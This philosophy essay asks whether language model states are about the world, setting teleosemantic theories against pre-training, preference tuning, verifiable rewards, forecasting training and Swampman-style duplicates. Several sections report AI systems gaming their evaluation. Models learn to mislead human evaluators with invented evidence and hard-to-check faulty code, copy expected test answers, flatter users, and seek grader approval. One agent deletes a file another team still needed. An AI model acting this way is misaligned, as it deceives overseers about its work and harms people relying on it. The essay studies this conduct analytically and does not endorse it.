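| Gives the true answer | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Gives the answer judges believe | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The first 900 questions don't favour either version. On the rest, training penalises true answers, so it favours the second version. The judges' choices would change if their beliefs changed and the facts didn't, but not if the facts changed without their noticing. The surviving states therefore seem to have survived because they matched the judges' beliefs, and their matching the facts seems to have been a side effect, like the noise a heart makes.

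However, the second version can win only if it can predict where the judges go wrong. Suppose instead that each judge makes careless slips on a different, random tenth of the questions. Then 90% of the judges prefer the true answer to every question, and no policy can do better than giving it. By the DPO calculation above, tuning could produce a model that gives the true answer 99% of the time, although every judge who trained it was wrong 10% of the time. Approval doesn't favour belief over truth here, because the majority's belief is true on every question.

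Real judges presumably make both kinds of mistake. If they share false beliefs about 4% of the questions and slip on another 6%, they approve the true answer 90% of the time and the answer they believe to be true 94% of the time. This gap depends on the shared mistakes, not on how often judges are wrong overall.

Developers can narrow the gap by having judges check replies against sources. If checking reduces the shared mistakes from 100 to 10, the second version's advantage shrinks to 1%. To gain that 1%, the model must learn which ten questions the judges get wrong. This may be easy if the ten mistakes follow from one popular misconception, but ten unrelated mistakes are harder to learn and bring little reward. Checking doesn't help when the sources contain the same mistake, as some websites in the voter-guide test did.

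### Approval as food

Someone who thinks that tuned states are about the facts can argue that approval was a useful training signal only because it matched the truth often enough. Developers, after all, wouldn't employ judges who knew nothing. Similarly, small dark specks are useful to a frog only because most are flies, and on most versions of teleosemantics the frog's state is about flies.

The comparison fails because a frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, while a model that repeats a judge's mistake gets its full reward. Approval plays the role for the model that food plays for the frog. Shea's requirement that a relation directly explain success excluded the pattern on an animal's retina, because matching that pattern helps only by way of the prey. It seems to exclude the facts here for the same reason, since matching the facts wins approval only by way of the judges' beliefs, which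 they help cause.

One reply is that a model's survival doesn't depend only on approval. Developers also test models on questions with known answers and may retrain or discard those that do badly. A model that had learned the judges' misconceptions would score worse on such a test, unless whoever wrote the answers shared them. This is a good reply where developers do this, but it relies on a further selection process, not on preference tuning itself.

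Another reply is that a model might match the judges' beliefs by first working out the facts, as it might when predicting text. For isolated facts this would be inefficient, because a list of 1,000 beliefs is shorter than a list of 1,000 facts with 100 corrections. It would be efficient if the facts were related in ways that the mistakes weren't, or if pre-training had already produced states that tracked the facts, so that tuning only had to add the corrections. The model would then have one state that tracked the capital of Australia and another that tracked whether judges were likely to get it wrong. The first state could be about Australia even though the reward depended on what the judges believed.

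Researchers could test whether a given model works this way. They would take questions where judges share a mistake, find the states that lead to the mistaken answer, and check whether an earlier layer carries the true answer. If altering that earlier state systematically changed the final answer, the model would be using the facts to arrive at the judges' belief. If no such state existed, it would be more natural to say that the model tracked only what judges thought.

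*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* takes the latter view of tuned models in general, concluding that fine-tuning shifts what they represent away from co-occurrence statistics and towards the beliefs that people express in text and in their labels on outputs. On this view, a model's internal state could be accurate even when it leads to a false English sentence, as with the Missouri answer.

The view also needs to specify whose beliefs count, and under what conditions. The judges' first impressions may differ from what they would believe after an hour of research. As their judgement becomes more careful, it comes closer to the facts, until this view differs from one that judges success by the facts only on questions where careful people would still be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is less dismissive of chatbots than its conclusion may sound, because it also argues that a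 system can be competent about worldly matters, at least as far as understanding goes, without its states being directed at the world.

### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu objects to the whole approach, arguing that "the grounding lives in the rater." In the frog's case, selection takes place in the world, the standard of success comes from the frog's own needs, and the frog that represents flies also goes hungry without them. The model, by contrast, is trained on text, and its standard of success comes from raters, who have the contact with the world that the model lacks. A rater compares a reply with beliefs that rest on experience, but the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less probable.

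A borrowed standard is a separate issue from a lack of contact, and it doesn't by itself prevent content. Suppose a trainer rewards a dog for sitting down next to boxes that the trainer believes contain explosives. The standard comes from the trainer, and the dog gains nothing but treats from finding explosives. Yet if the dog goes by smell, it seems right to say that its state is about explosives, and that the state is wrong when a similar-smelling cleaning fluid triggers it.

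Now suppose the trainer is wrong about one box in ten. A dog that goes by smell earns treats at 90% of the boxes the trainer has in mind, while a dog that watches the trainer's posture can earn treats at every one. What each dog represents depends on which cue it uses. Unlike the dogs, a language model has to infer both the facts and the judges' opinions from text, which makes it harder to tell which of the two it relies on. This supports Cojocariu's objection in part, because it shows that finding out what tuned states are about is difficult, but it doesn't prove that they are about nothing outside text.

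*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that models are open to truths about the world only through the people who supply training data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. It infers that nothing guarantees that a model represents the world. But something can have a function without any guarantee that it will perform it. Someone with a bar magnet can mislead Dretske's bacteria, and teleosemantic theories that count this as an error do so because the bacteria's own magnets have a function that outsiders can interfere with.

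Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where they soon come to use "outside" to mean a lethal vacuum. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, and will do so until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. He concludes that its states vary with text about a world and not with the world. The example shows that a model has no continuous contact with its surroundings unless someone provides it. But a frog in a place full of dark specks and no flies would also keep snapping, and it would be misrepresenting the specks as flies. The model on Mars could likewise be misrepresenting its surroundings. Cojocariu himself calls it a map of Earth, which implies that it is about something other than text.

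### Models that learned to convince

How far approval and correctness diverge in practice is an empirical question. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separately measured whether an answer was correct, whether a person thought it was correct, and the reward used in training as a substitute for that person's judgment.

In one task, the model answered multiple-choice questions about passages averaging some 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from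 the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained to imitate people who had judged arguments without a time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers first watched how evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

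| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: untimed human judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

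In all three cases, the models became more convincing but barely more often correct. With the first reward, evaluators of the tuned model did worse than chance.

The tuned question-answering model invented evidence, such as precise statistics, that readers found more persuasive, and it contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The tuned programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. Its faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one case the tuned model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the untuned model's program, yet only the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator tried.

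Evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the result wasn't due to less effort. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after tuning, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on correctness itself, correctness did improve, and wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison makes it likely that the problem came from the gap between the reward and the truth, not from reinforcement learning as such.

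The programming task also shows how large that gap can be. Evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other and at 0.59 with the two-test reward, but at only 0.49 with whether the program actually worked. As in the constructed example, the training signal predicted people's verdicts better than correctness did.

But the evaluators mostly had no opinion about a passage before they read the model's argument, so the model led them to form a belief rather than matching one they already held. This poses a difficulty for both the claim that tuned states represent human beliefs and the claim that they represent facts, because a state that makes an argument more convincing may just track which kinds of argument people accept.

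A tuned model might still represent the right answer internally while arguing for the wrong one. Wen and colleagues tried to detect faulty programs with a probing method that had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code. On their own tuned model, the method did little better than chance. This is only weak evidence that the model did not represent correctness internally, because the method built its probe from yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the model was a helpful AI. The model may also have failed to identify its programs as faulty.

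The models in this study were small, with about seven billion weights each, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current chatbot misleads people. "Correct" also meant something different in the two tasks. For the passages, it meant the verdict of three to five readers who had no time limit, so that part of the study compared hurried opinion with careful opinion. Careful opinion is probably a good guide to the facts, though, when anyone can reread the passage.

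Flattery is a simpler way to win approval. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to approve flawed replies that are assertive, long-winded or sycophantic, and a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. The model in the constructed example had to learn the judges' mistakes in advance, but a flattering model often doesn't need to, because users reveal their opinions in the prompt. Suppose two people ask for the capital of Australia, and the second adds that it must be Sydney. If the model answers "Canberra" to the first and "Sydney" to the second, then whatever caused the difference was tracking the user's opinion, since the capital was the same both times. The model could still have another state that tracks the capital, so the test shows what the *answer* depends on, not everything the model represents.

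### Whether so small a step could create content

Grindrod has a different objection to the argument from post-training. He thinks it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" determined whether a model has content. Pre-training usually takes the most computing power, time and money. GPT-3 already produced impressive conversation before any tuning, and it beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks. Grindrod argues that people only ask whether these models mean anything because they perform so well, and that tuning isn't what made them perform well. He doesn't claim that content requires good performance.

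Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this confuses how capable a system is with whether its states have content. Simple organisms can have states with content, and complex systems could produce impressive outputs without any. Tuning may add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a standard that concerns the world. This reply seems right within its limits, since a small change can give a system a task. Shea's machine acquired the task of reaching its charger when a single stored number stopped changing. Grindrod's objection also has less force if pre-trained states already represent the world, as *Are language models rational?* allows, because tuning would then change the standard for states that already had content.

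The premise that tuning is marginal is also less plausible than it was. In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that fine-tuning has become "more and more central" to what models can do. But on their view, what tuning rewards matters more than how much of it there is. A program marks some of the exercises in post-training, so more post-training doesn't by itself strengthen an argument about human judges. More training on approval could also make a model better at flattery.

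The reply doesn't answer every version of Grindrod's worry. Most of the states that lead a chatbot to say "Warsaw" presumably came from pre-training. Tuning gives them a function only if it kept them *because* they carried information about Poland, and some preference data can't select for that information. If both replies in a pair name Warsaw and differ only in tone, the judge's choice doesn't reward getting the capital right. The penalty on drift may then preserve the state behind "Warsaw", but it would also preserve a state that led the model to name the wrong city.

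## Success checked by tests, outcomes and physical action

In preference tuning, the reward always depends on someone's opinion of the answer rather than directly on the facts. For some tasks, developers can replace that opinion with a program that runs a piece of code, checks a proof or looks up whether a predicted event took place. Cojocariu located the grounding of a tuned model in its raters. If raters were the only possible source of grounding, a model trained without them would have none.

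### One update, step by step

A *verifiable reward* is a training signal that such a check computes. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training on rewards. For example, the task might be to write a program, and the check might be a set of tests.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
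2. The check runs every program and gives a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two pass.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.25, from each reward. The passing answers get an *advantage* of 0.75 and the others get −0.25.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less probable.

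If Rᵢ is the reward of answer yᵢ and R̄ is the average, the weights move in the direction

Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ ln π(yᵢ)

where ∇ ln π(yᵢ) is the direction that raises the log-probability of yᵢ fastest. If all eight programs pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and this signal leaves the weights alone. Like natural selection, the method needs variation to work on. It also rewards whole answers, so a passing program's pointless comments become more probable along with the lines that made it work. Over many updates such accidents should tend to cancel out, because they turn up in failing programs too.

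No rater appears in these steps, but people still have a part in every check of this kind.

| Check | What decides whether an answer passes | Where people's mistakes can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests for code | What the program does on the chosen inputs | The choice of inputs and the expected outputs |
| Proof checker | Whether each step follows by fixed rules | The translation of the problem into formal language |
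| Outcome of a forecast event | What happened, as someone recorded it | The wording of the question and the record |
| Robot moving a cup | Where the cup ends up | The camera or person that reports whether it arrived |

A developer who writes a test decides what counts as passing, but whether a program passes depends on how it behaves, whatever the developer believes. Similarly, someone who bets on rain chooses the bet but doesn't control the weather. The developer's false beliefs about how the program *ought* to behave can still affect the result, because they can make the expected outputs wrong. The objection about raters therefore still applies to the standard, though not to individual answers judged by it. As the dog that sniffs out explosives showed, a system's states can have content even when the standard comes from someone else.

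### Rewards from events that had not happened yet

In forecasting, nobody knows the right answer when the model gives its own. The model gives a probability p, and the reward is usually the negative *Brier score*, −(p − z)², where z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has a chance c of happening, the expected reward is

−(p − c)² − c(1 − c)

which is highest when p = c. In pre-training, the best probabilities matched the frequencies in text. Here they match the chances of events. Suppose 95% of commentators write that a bill will pass, and bills in its position pass 60% of the time. Training on the commentary favours "will pass" at 95%. Under the Brier reward, a forecast of 95% loses 0.36 on average and a forecast of 60% loses 0.24.

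Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a language model released in July 2025, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. All the forecast dates fell after the model's release, so it can't have memorised the outcomes in pre-training. It made 3,965 forecasts, including several for the same event at different dates. For each forecast, it could search for news articles available by that date, read them and run calculations. The reward was the negative Brier score, with a penalty for badly formatted answers.

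The researchers then tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026. The share of forecasts whose top choice was right rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). Giving each outcome the same probability scored 0.771. On a second set of questions, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9%. An earlier system, *FutureWorld* (2026), trained agents for eight days on live questions as they resolved and also improved their forecasts.

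Better scores don't by themselves show that training favoured states that track events, because a model could also improve by becoming more cautious about everything. When Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models no articles, the trained one was still better by 0.035, and some of that may be general caution. But when both models were given the same articles, its lead grew to about 0.06, and making every forecast more cautious wouldn't change which outcome a model ranks first. Other models also forecast slightly better from the articles the trained model had found than from those the original had found. So part of the improvement seems to come from extracting information about particular events from the news.

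On Shea's theory, the outcome is the better candidate for what the trained model's states are about, and expert opinion is more like the pattern on an animal's retina. A sceptic could say that the model tracks informed opinion, since articles are full of it and the model had a lot to gain from following the crowd's forecasts, which were still better than its own. But matching an expert's belief earns reward here only when the belief matches what happens, whereas in preference tuning the facts earned reward only by way of what judges believed.

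The reward still depends on a record of the event, which can be wrong. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on about 50,000 questions derived from news stories, so a reporter's mistake could become the "right" answer. This matters less than it did with judges, because the model would have to predict the mistake before the event to be rewarded for it, which is hard unless reporters always err in the same direction.

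Chance is a bigger problem, because a single outcome can favour the worse forecast. If an event with a 20% chance happens, a forecast of 90% has a squared error of 0.01 and a forecast of 20% has one of 0.64, although the second forecast was better. A reward based on this error identifies accurate probabilities only over many events. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises it.

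What training selects for can even depend on a detail of the arithmetic. GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. Small differences between forecasts then change the score about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the spread removes that difference, so the updates push the model as if the chance were

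(0.8/1) / (0.8/1 + 0.2/4) ≈ 0.94

Ye and colleagues derived the general formula, then tested it. Models trained with the extra division became overconfident, though their top choices were correct about as often. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise favours accuracy over honest probabilities. In such cases the outcomes come from the world, but the model still learns to meet a slightly different standard from the one its developers intended.

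### Whether mathematics counts as world

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms and earlier results. A valid proof would pass even if every mathematician expected the statement to be false. A model rewarded when its proofs pass therefore has to meet a standard other than the statistics of text or human belief.

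It is less clear that the *world* sets this standard. Which statements follow from which axioms doesn't depend on anything that happens, and numbers don't cause anything, so a theory that requires a causal link can't easily explain how any state could be about them. This is an old difficulty for naturalistic theories of human mathematical thought, so it isn't an objection to language models in particular. The case resembles Othello, where the moves and the rules determine the position. On a teleosemantic account, an internal state that marks an invalid step as valid can be wrong, because the model was rewarded for tracking validity. But this doesn't support the claim that the same model has states about Missouri's ballot.

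Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the claim someone meant to prove. Suppose someone formalising a claim about whole numbers greater than 10 mistakenly adds the assumption that the numbers are less than 5. No number meets both conditions, so Lean will accept a short proof of the formal statement even if the intended claim is false.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

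Slips like that are presumably uncommon, but test suites for code nearly always leave something out. For example, a program might have to determine whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years that aren't divisible by 400. Suppose the tests cover only 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024.

| Program | Tests passed | Years answered correctly, 1901–2100 |
|---|---|---|
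| The full rule | 4 of 4 | 200 of 200 |
| "Yes" if divisible by 4 | 4 of 4 | 199 of 200 |
| "Yes" for 2020 and 2024 only | 4 of 4 | 153 of 200 |

All three programs earn the full reward. Did training on this suite select for writing a correct program, or for passing these tests?

If the model can see the tests, it may do best by copying the expected answers. Suppose that four of its eight answers attempt the task and two of those pass, while the other four copy from the test file and all pass. The average reward is 0.75. The attempts have advantages of 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −0.75, which add up to −1, while the copies' advantages add up to +1. The update makes the two successful attempts more probable, but overall it favours copying. It is hard to describe the function selected here as anything but passing the tests, because matching the test file explains the success.

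Hidden tests change this, especially if the developer draws new years at random each time. A program then passes because it is right about whichever years come up, and the model can't prepare for particular ones. Four random years between 1901 and 2100 would expose the third program 66% of the time, but would expose the second, which is wrong only about 2100, just 2% of the time. Drawing 400 years would expose the second program 87% of the time. How far training selects for a *correct* program therefore depends on which errors the tests can catch. If they catch almost none of the errors that separate two rules, there may be no fact about which rule the model was supposed to follow, just as there may be no fact about whether the frog represents flies or flying food.

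A model that games a test still has to track something, such as which inputs the test file contains, and it can get this wrong. If the developer replaces 2024 with 2028, the third program fails. Cheating therefore bears more on what a model's states are about than on whether they are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features that matter for reward without categorizing things as people do, and "input that the tests will cover" might be one such feature.

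### Evidence that models learn to please the grader

*Reward hacking* is the usual name for getting a high score by exploiting the check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for a broader tendency, called reward-seeking, where a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded one style of Python code while another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. If a model follows the grader, its two copies will write different code, and the size of the difference measures how strongly the model follows the grader.

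The difference grew from the early versions to the late ones. It stayed near zero when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that others had deliberately trained to reward-hack. On one coding feature, they found a difference of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The results give fairly direct evidence that training made o3 more sensitive to its graders' preferences, though this evidence comes from one run focused on capabilities, before any safety training. The documents were fiction, so a reward-seeking model that changed its code to suit them would be misrepresenting the grader.

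*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports an experiment that altered the training itself. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 tasks it knew to be hackable, and the model came to pursue reward by improper means in other settings too. Because the history of selection is known, the result is more useful for questions about function than observations of finished models are.

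Most published figures on cheating come from observing finished models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, lists how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

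These rates do not show which models learned to do tasks and which learned to pass checks, because they measure current behaviour, whereas a selected-effect function depends on what earned reward in the past. A low rate could mean that training never rewarded cheating, or that it did and the developer later trained the habit away. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. This improves the test, but it also means that the cheating it observes is at most a generalisation from whatever training rewarded. The category of cheating also includes bad behaviour that is not obviously a way of fooling a check. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

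Models can also cheat for reasons other than having been rewarded for cheating. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that training on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can make a model do it more or less. The immediate situation also matters. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Seeing a teammate's work doesn't change an agent's weights, so the increase can't be due to a difference in what training selected.

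### Cameras and robot bodies

A robot that has to put a cup on a shelf seems to avoid these problems, because the cup is either on the shelf or it isn't. Many people think this kind of contact with things is what language models lack. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They aren't necessary if training on text alone can select for states that track the world, and forecasting strengthens the argument that it can. To show that they aren't sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière use systems that have cameras or bodies but the wrong history.

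Coelho Mollo and Millière's first case is CLIP, a 2021 model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns each image and caption into a vector, and training moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs apart. They doubt that this gives CLIP's states any function beyond matching. This seems too strict, given what they say about Othello-GPT. If predicting moves can select for states that track the board, matching captions to photographs could select for states that track what is in the photographs, and dogs affect photographs more directly than they affect prose. Still, processing images doesn't settle whether CLIP has states about dogs, which depends on the same argument as whether a pre-trained language model does.

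A clearer case is SayCan, a 2022 robot system. Its language model breaks an instruction into simple actions, which a separate controller carries out. The language model's weights are frozen, so it doesn't change when the robot drops a cup. Adding the robot therefore gave the model's states no new function, whatever they were about before. The same is true of systems such as Flamingo, which attach an image processor to a frozen language model.

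Models of a third sort learn from action. RT-2, Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence are trained to turn images and instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the system choose actions that succeed. Whether this is so depends on the training signal. The training data include recorded movements, and if a developer trains a model only to reproduce these, the loss measures how closely its movements match the recording, not whether it completed the task, such as putting a cup on a shelf. The model is then predicting what an operator did, as a language model predicts what a writer wrote. Success affects this training only because people recorded or kept demonstrations that worked. When the robot attempts the task itself and a sensor detects the result, its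 own success is rewarded. Even then, it could learn to hold its gripper in front of the camera so that it only appears to be grasping the cup.

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how any of this differs from an ordinary feedback controller, such as a car's cruise control. People tune both and judge whether both succeed. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't refute the theory, which already allows a thermometer to misrepresent the temperature. A cruise control whose speed reading is too high is wrong about the car's speed, whatever an engineer thinks. Kryszak also asks why the argument treats perception and embodiment separately when even the simplest insect has both, coupled by feedback. Coupling does matter, and robots trained on their own successes have it. But perception provides information about things, while the results of action provide a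 standard of success, and a system can get these from separate sources. In the forecasting study, the information came from news articles and the standard from recorded outcomes.

Harnad would presumably answer that the articles consist of words, and that a system can't learn what words mean entirely from other words. This objection is about what words mean to a system, not whether its states have correctness conditions.

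Perception does seem necessary for some contents. Coelho Mollo and Millière's uranium example works because uranium is a kind of thing that many people have written about. Nobody has written about the cup now on a particular table, so a model can have states about that cup only if something such as a camera, a sensor or a person describing the table connects the model to it.

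## Function without a training history: duplicates, copies and artefacts

If a model's states get their content from training, someone who has the model's complete file and can watch every activation may still be unable to tell what those states are about. Their content depends on what the weights did in the past, which the file doesn't record. Philosophers have argued over a human version of this problem since 1987, when Donald Davidson imagined a man with no past.

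### Swampman

In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the matter there forms an exact replica of a living person. The replica, Swampman, walks away, avoids the trees and answers questions. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so selection has never favoured any state of his brain. Teleosemantics therefore implies that these states represent nothing. On this view, if bad light leads him to call a horse a dog, his brain hasn't misrepresented the horse. Davidson himself thought that Swampman would have no thoughts, but many people find this hard to believe because Swampman gets around as well as they do.

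Papineau describes two replies to the Swampman objection. The first accepts that Swampman has no representations, on the grounds that a good theory can overrule intuition, as zoology did when it stopped classifying whales as fish. The second treats teleosemantics as a discovery about the representations that actually exist, like the discovery that water is H₂O. An imaginary Swampman doesn't refute teleosemantics, just as an imaginary liquid that resembles water but has a different composition doesn't refute chemistry. Papineau admits that a real Swampman would refute teleosemantics, because systems with representations would then not all share a history of selection.

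### Two files with the same weights

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the thought experiment to language models. Developers train one model in the usual way. They never train a second, the *Swamp LLM*, but its random starting weights happen to match the first model's trained weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the Swamp LLM's states have no content, because it has no causal history that could have given those states information about the world, and no history of selection to make some of its answers successes and others failures.

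Nobody will ever come across a Swamp LLM. Even a small model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, and the chance of random bits matching them all is about 1 in 10 to the power of 34 billion. This example therefore doesn't threaten Papineau's second reply, but the verdict is still strange. If we run the trained model and the Swamp LLM on the same prompt, with the same random choices of tokens, every activation will be the same, so no probe or intervention could tell them apart. Yet if both answer that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a state of the trained model may have misrepresented Australia, while the identical state of the Swamp LLM has misrepresented nothing.

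History does matter to some things in this way. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from. But we attribute content to a system to explain what it does, and these two files do the same things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the explanations differ. If Australia had made Melbourne its capital, people would have written different things and the trained model would have ended up with different weights, but the Swamp LLM's weights would have been the same. Its stored "facts" match the world by coincidence, which seems a good reason to deny that they carry information about it. That reason doesn't apply to what the model takes from its prompts. If someone gives it a news report about a flood, its activations depend on the report, and therefore on the flood. Coelho Mollo and Millière say only that the Swamp LLM lacks such relations when it first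 comes into being, so after that their case rests mainly on its lack of functions.

As Landau and Keren explain, Shea holds that a Swampman has no settled content at first but gains it by interacting with things and learning from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same of the Swamp LLM, and think even brief fine-tuning would begin to give its states functions.

This has an odd result if the fine-tuning uses verifiable rewards. A duplicate that passed every test would get no weight updates and so no functions, while a worse one that failed half the tests would get both. To avoid favouring the worse model, Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to say that a state can also gain a function when training leaves it unchanged because the model passed. That is reasonable, since selection often works by keeping what already does well. But then a developer could give the Swamp LLM's states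 content by testing the model and leaving its weights unchanged. It is hard to see why ordinary use couldn't do the same, when people keep a model because its answers are right and would drop it if they weren't.

In another thought experiment, *Lucky Pre-Training*, a model has had only pre-training but happens to end up with the weights of a fully tuned one. Unlike the Swamp LLM, it has a history of learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that it has whatever content pre-training can supply, but that states which get their content from preference tuning in the tuned model have none in this one. Someone who thinks that pre-trained models represent word statistics might instead say that a state in the lucky model is about how people use the word "Canberra", while the same state in the tuned model is about Canberra, or what judges believe about it.

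An exact match is again impossible, but developers now come close to this situation in another way. The web contains a lot of text written by tuned chatbots, so a model can pick up some of their habits in pre-training, before any judge has assessed its own replies.

### Copied files, distilled models and new uses

Copying a trained model is different because the copy has a history. In her paper defending selected-effect functions, Millikan gives two ways for a thing to have a function. The thing can be a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that performed the function, and exist because they performed it. Or it can be produced by something whose own function is to do a job by producing such things. A downloaded model fits the first description, and the activations it produces during a conversation fit the second.

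A defective copy also inherits the original's functions. If a download error changes some of the weights and the model then outputs that Paris is in Spain, the damaged part fails to do what it is supposed to do, like a heart with a birth defect. A Swamp LLM that had the same weights as the damaged file by chance would have no fault, because it isn't a copy of anything.

Copying can also be a form of selection. People download some models far more often than others, partly because those models answer well. This could give a model as a whole the function of answering well, whatever its training rewarded. It is less likely to give functions to particular states, because users choose between whole models.

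Copying a single state out of its model is less likely to preserve content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports inserting an activation pattern from one model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. Compared with a control, the pattern shifted Phi-3's output towards what Phi-3 would associate with the original input. But when Phi-3 wrote freely, the content diverged from Qwen2's. The researchers claim to have transferred only the vehicle. Consumer theories such as Millikan's would predict this, because Phi-3's later layers had no history of using that pattern, but a poor fit between the two models could also have caused it.

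*Distillation* falls between copying and training. Developers train one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each token. The loss is the cross-entropy used in pre-training, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the frequencies in text. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 70% and "Sydney" 30%, the student's loss is lowest when it gives the same probabilities. The student is therefore trained to match the teacher even where the teacher is wrong, much as a tuned model is trained to match its judges.

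Papineau allows functions to pass from one generation to the next without genes, and a student model might inherit the function of answering correctly in this way. But the student copies the teacher's answers, not its weights, and may produce those answers by a different internal process. The case for inheritance is therefore stronger for the student's answers than for the internal states behind them, which training kept because they reproduced what the teacher would say.

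Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that when developers build a trained model into a larger system without changing its weights, the system inherits any content the model already had. This is plausible if the model goes on doing the same job. But suppose an American school system trains a model to mark spelling, and an English school then uses the same file. One internal state becomes active at the word "colour" and leads the model to mark it as wrong. If we go by the model's history, this state means that the spelling isn't American, which is still true in England, and the school has put the model to a use for which its states weren't selected. But a teacher there would more naturally say that the model was wrong about the spelling.

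### Functions that come from use

Williams agrees with this teacher in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, the abstract of a talk. Etiological functions are those that derive from history, as selected-effect functions do. The programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, ESPP (2026), lists the talk for 2 July 2026. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, showed no full paper on the subject in June, so parts of Williams's account remain a sketch.

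Williams starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts, which people make and use for various purposes. A system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its makers trained it only to predict tokens. A component of the system has the deployment function of doing something if doing it helps the system perform its own function. If an internal state helps the chatbot answer questions about ballots by carrying information about ballots, carrying that information is the state's function.

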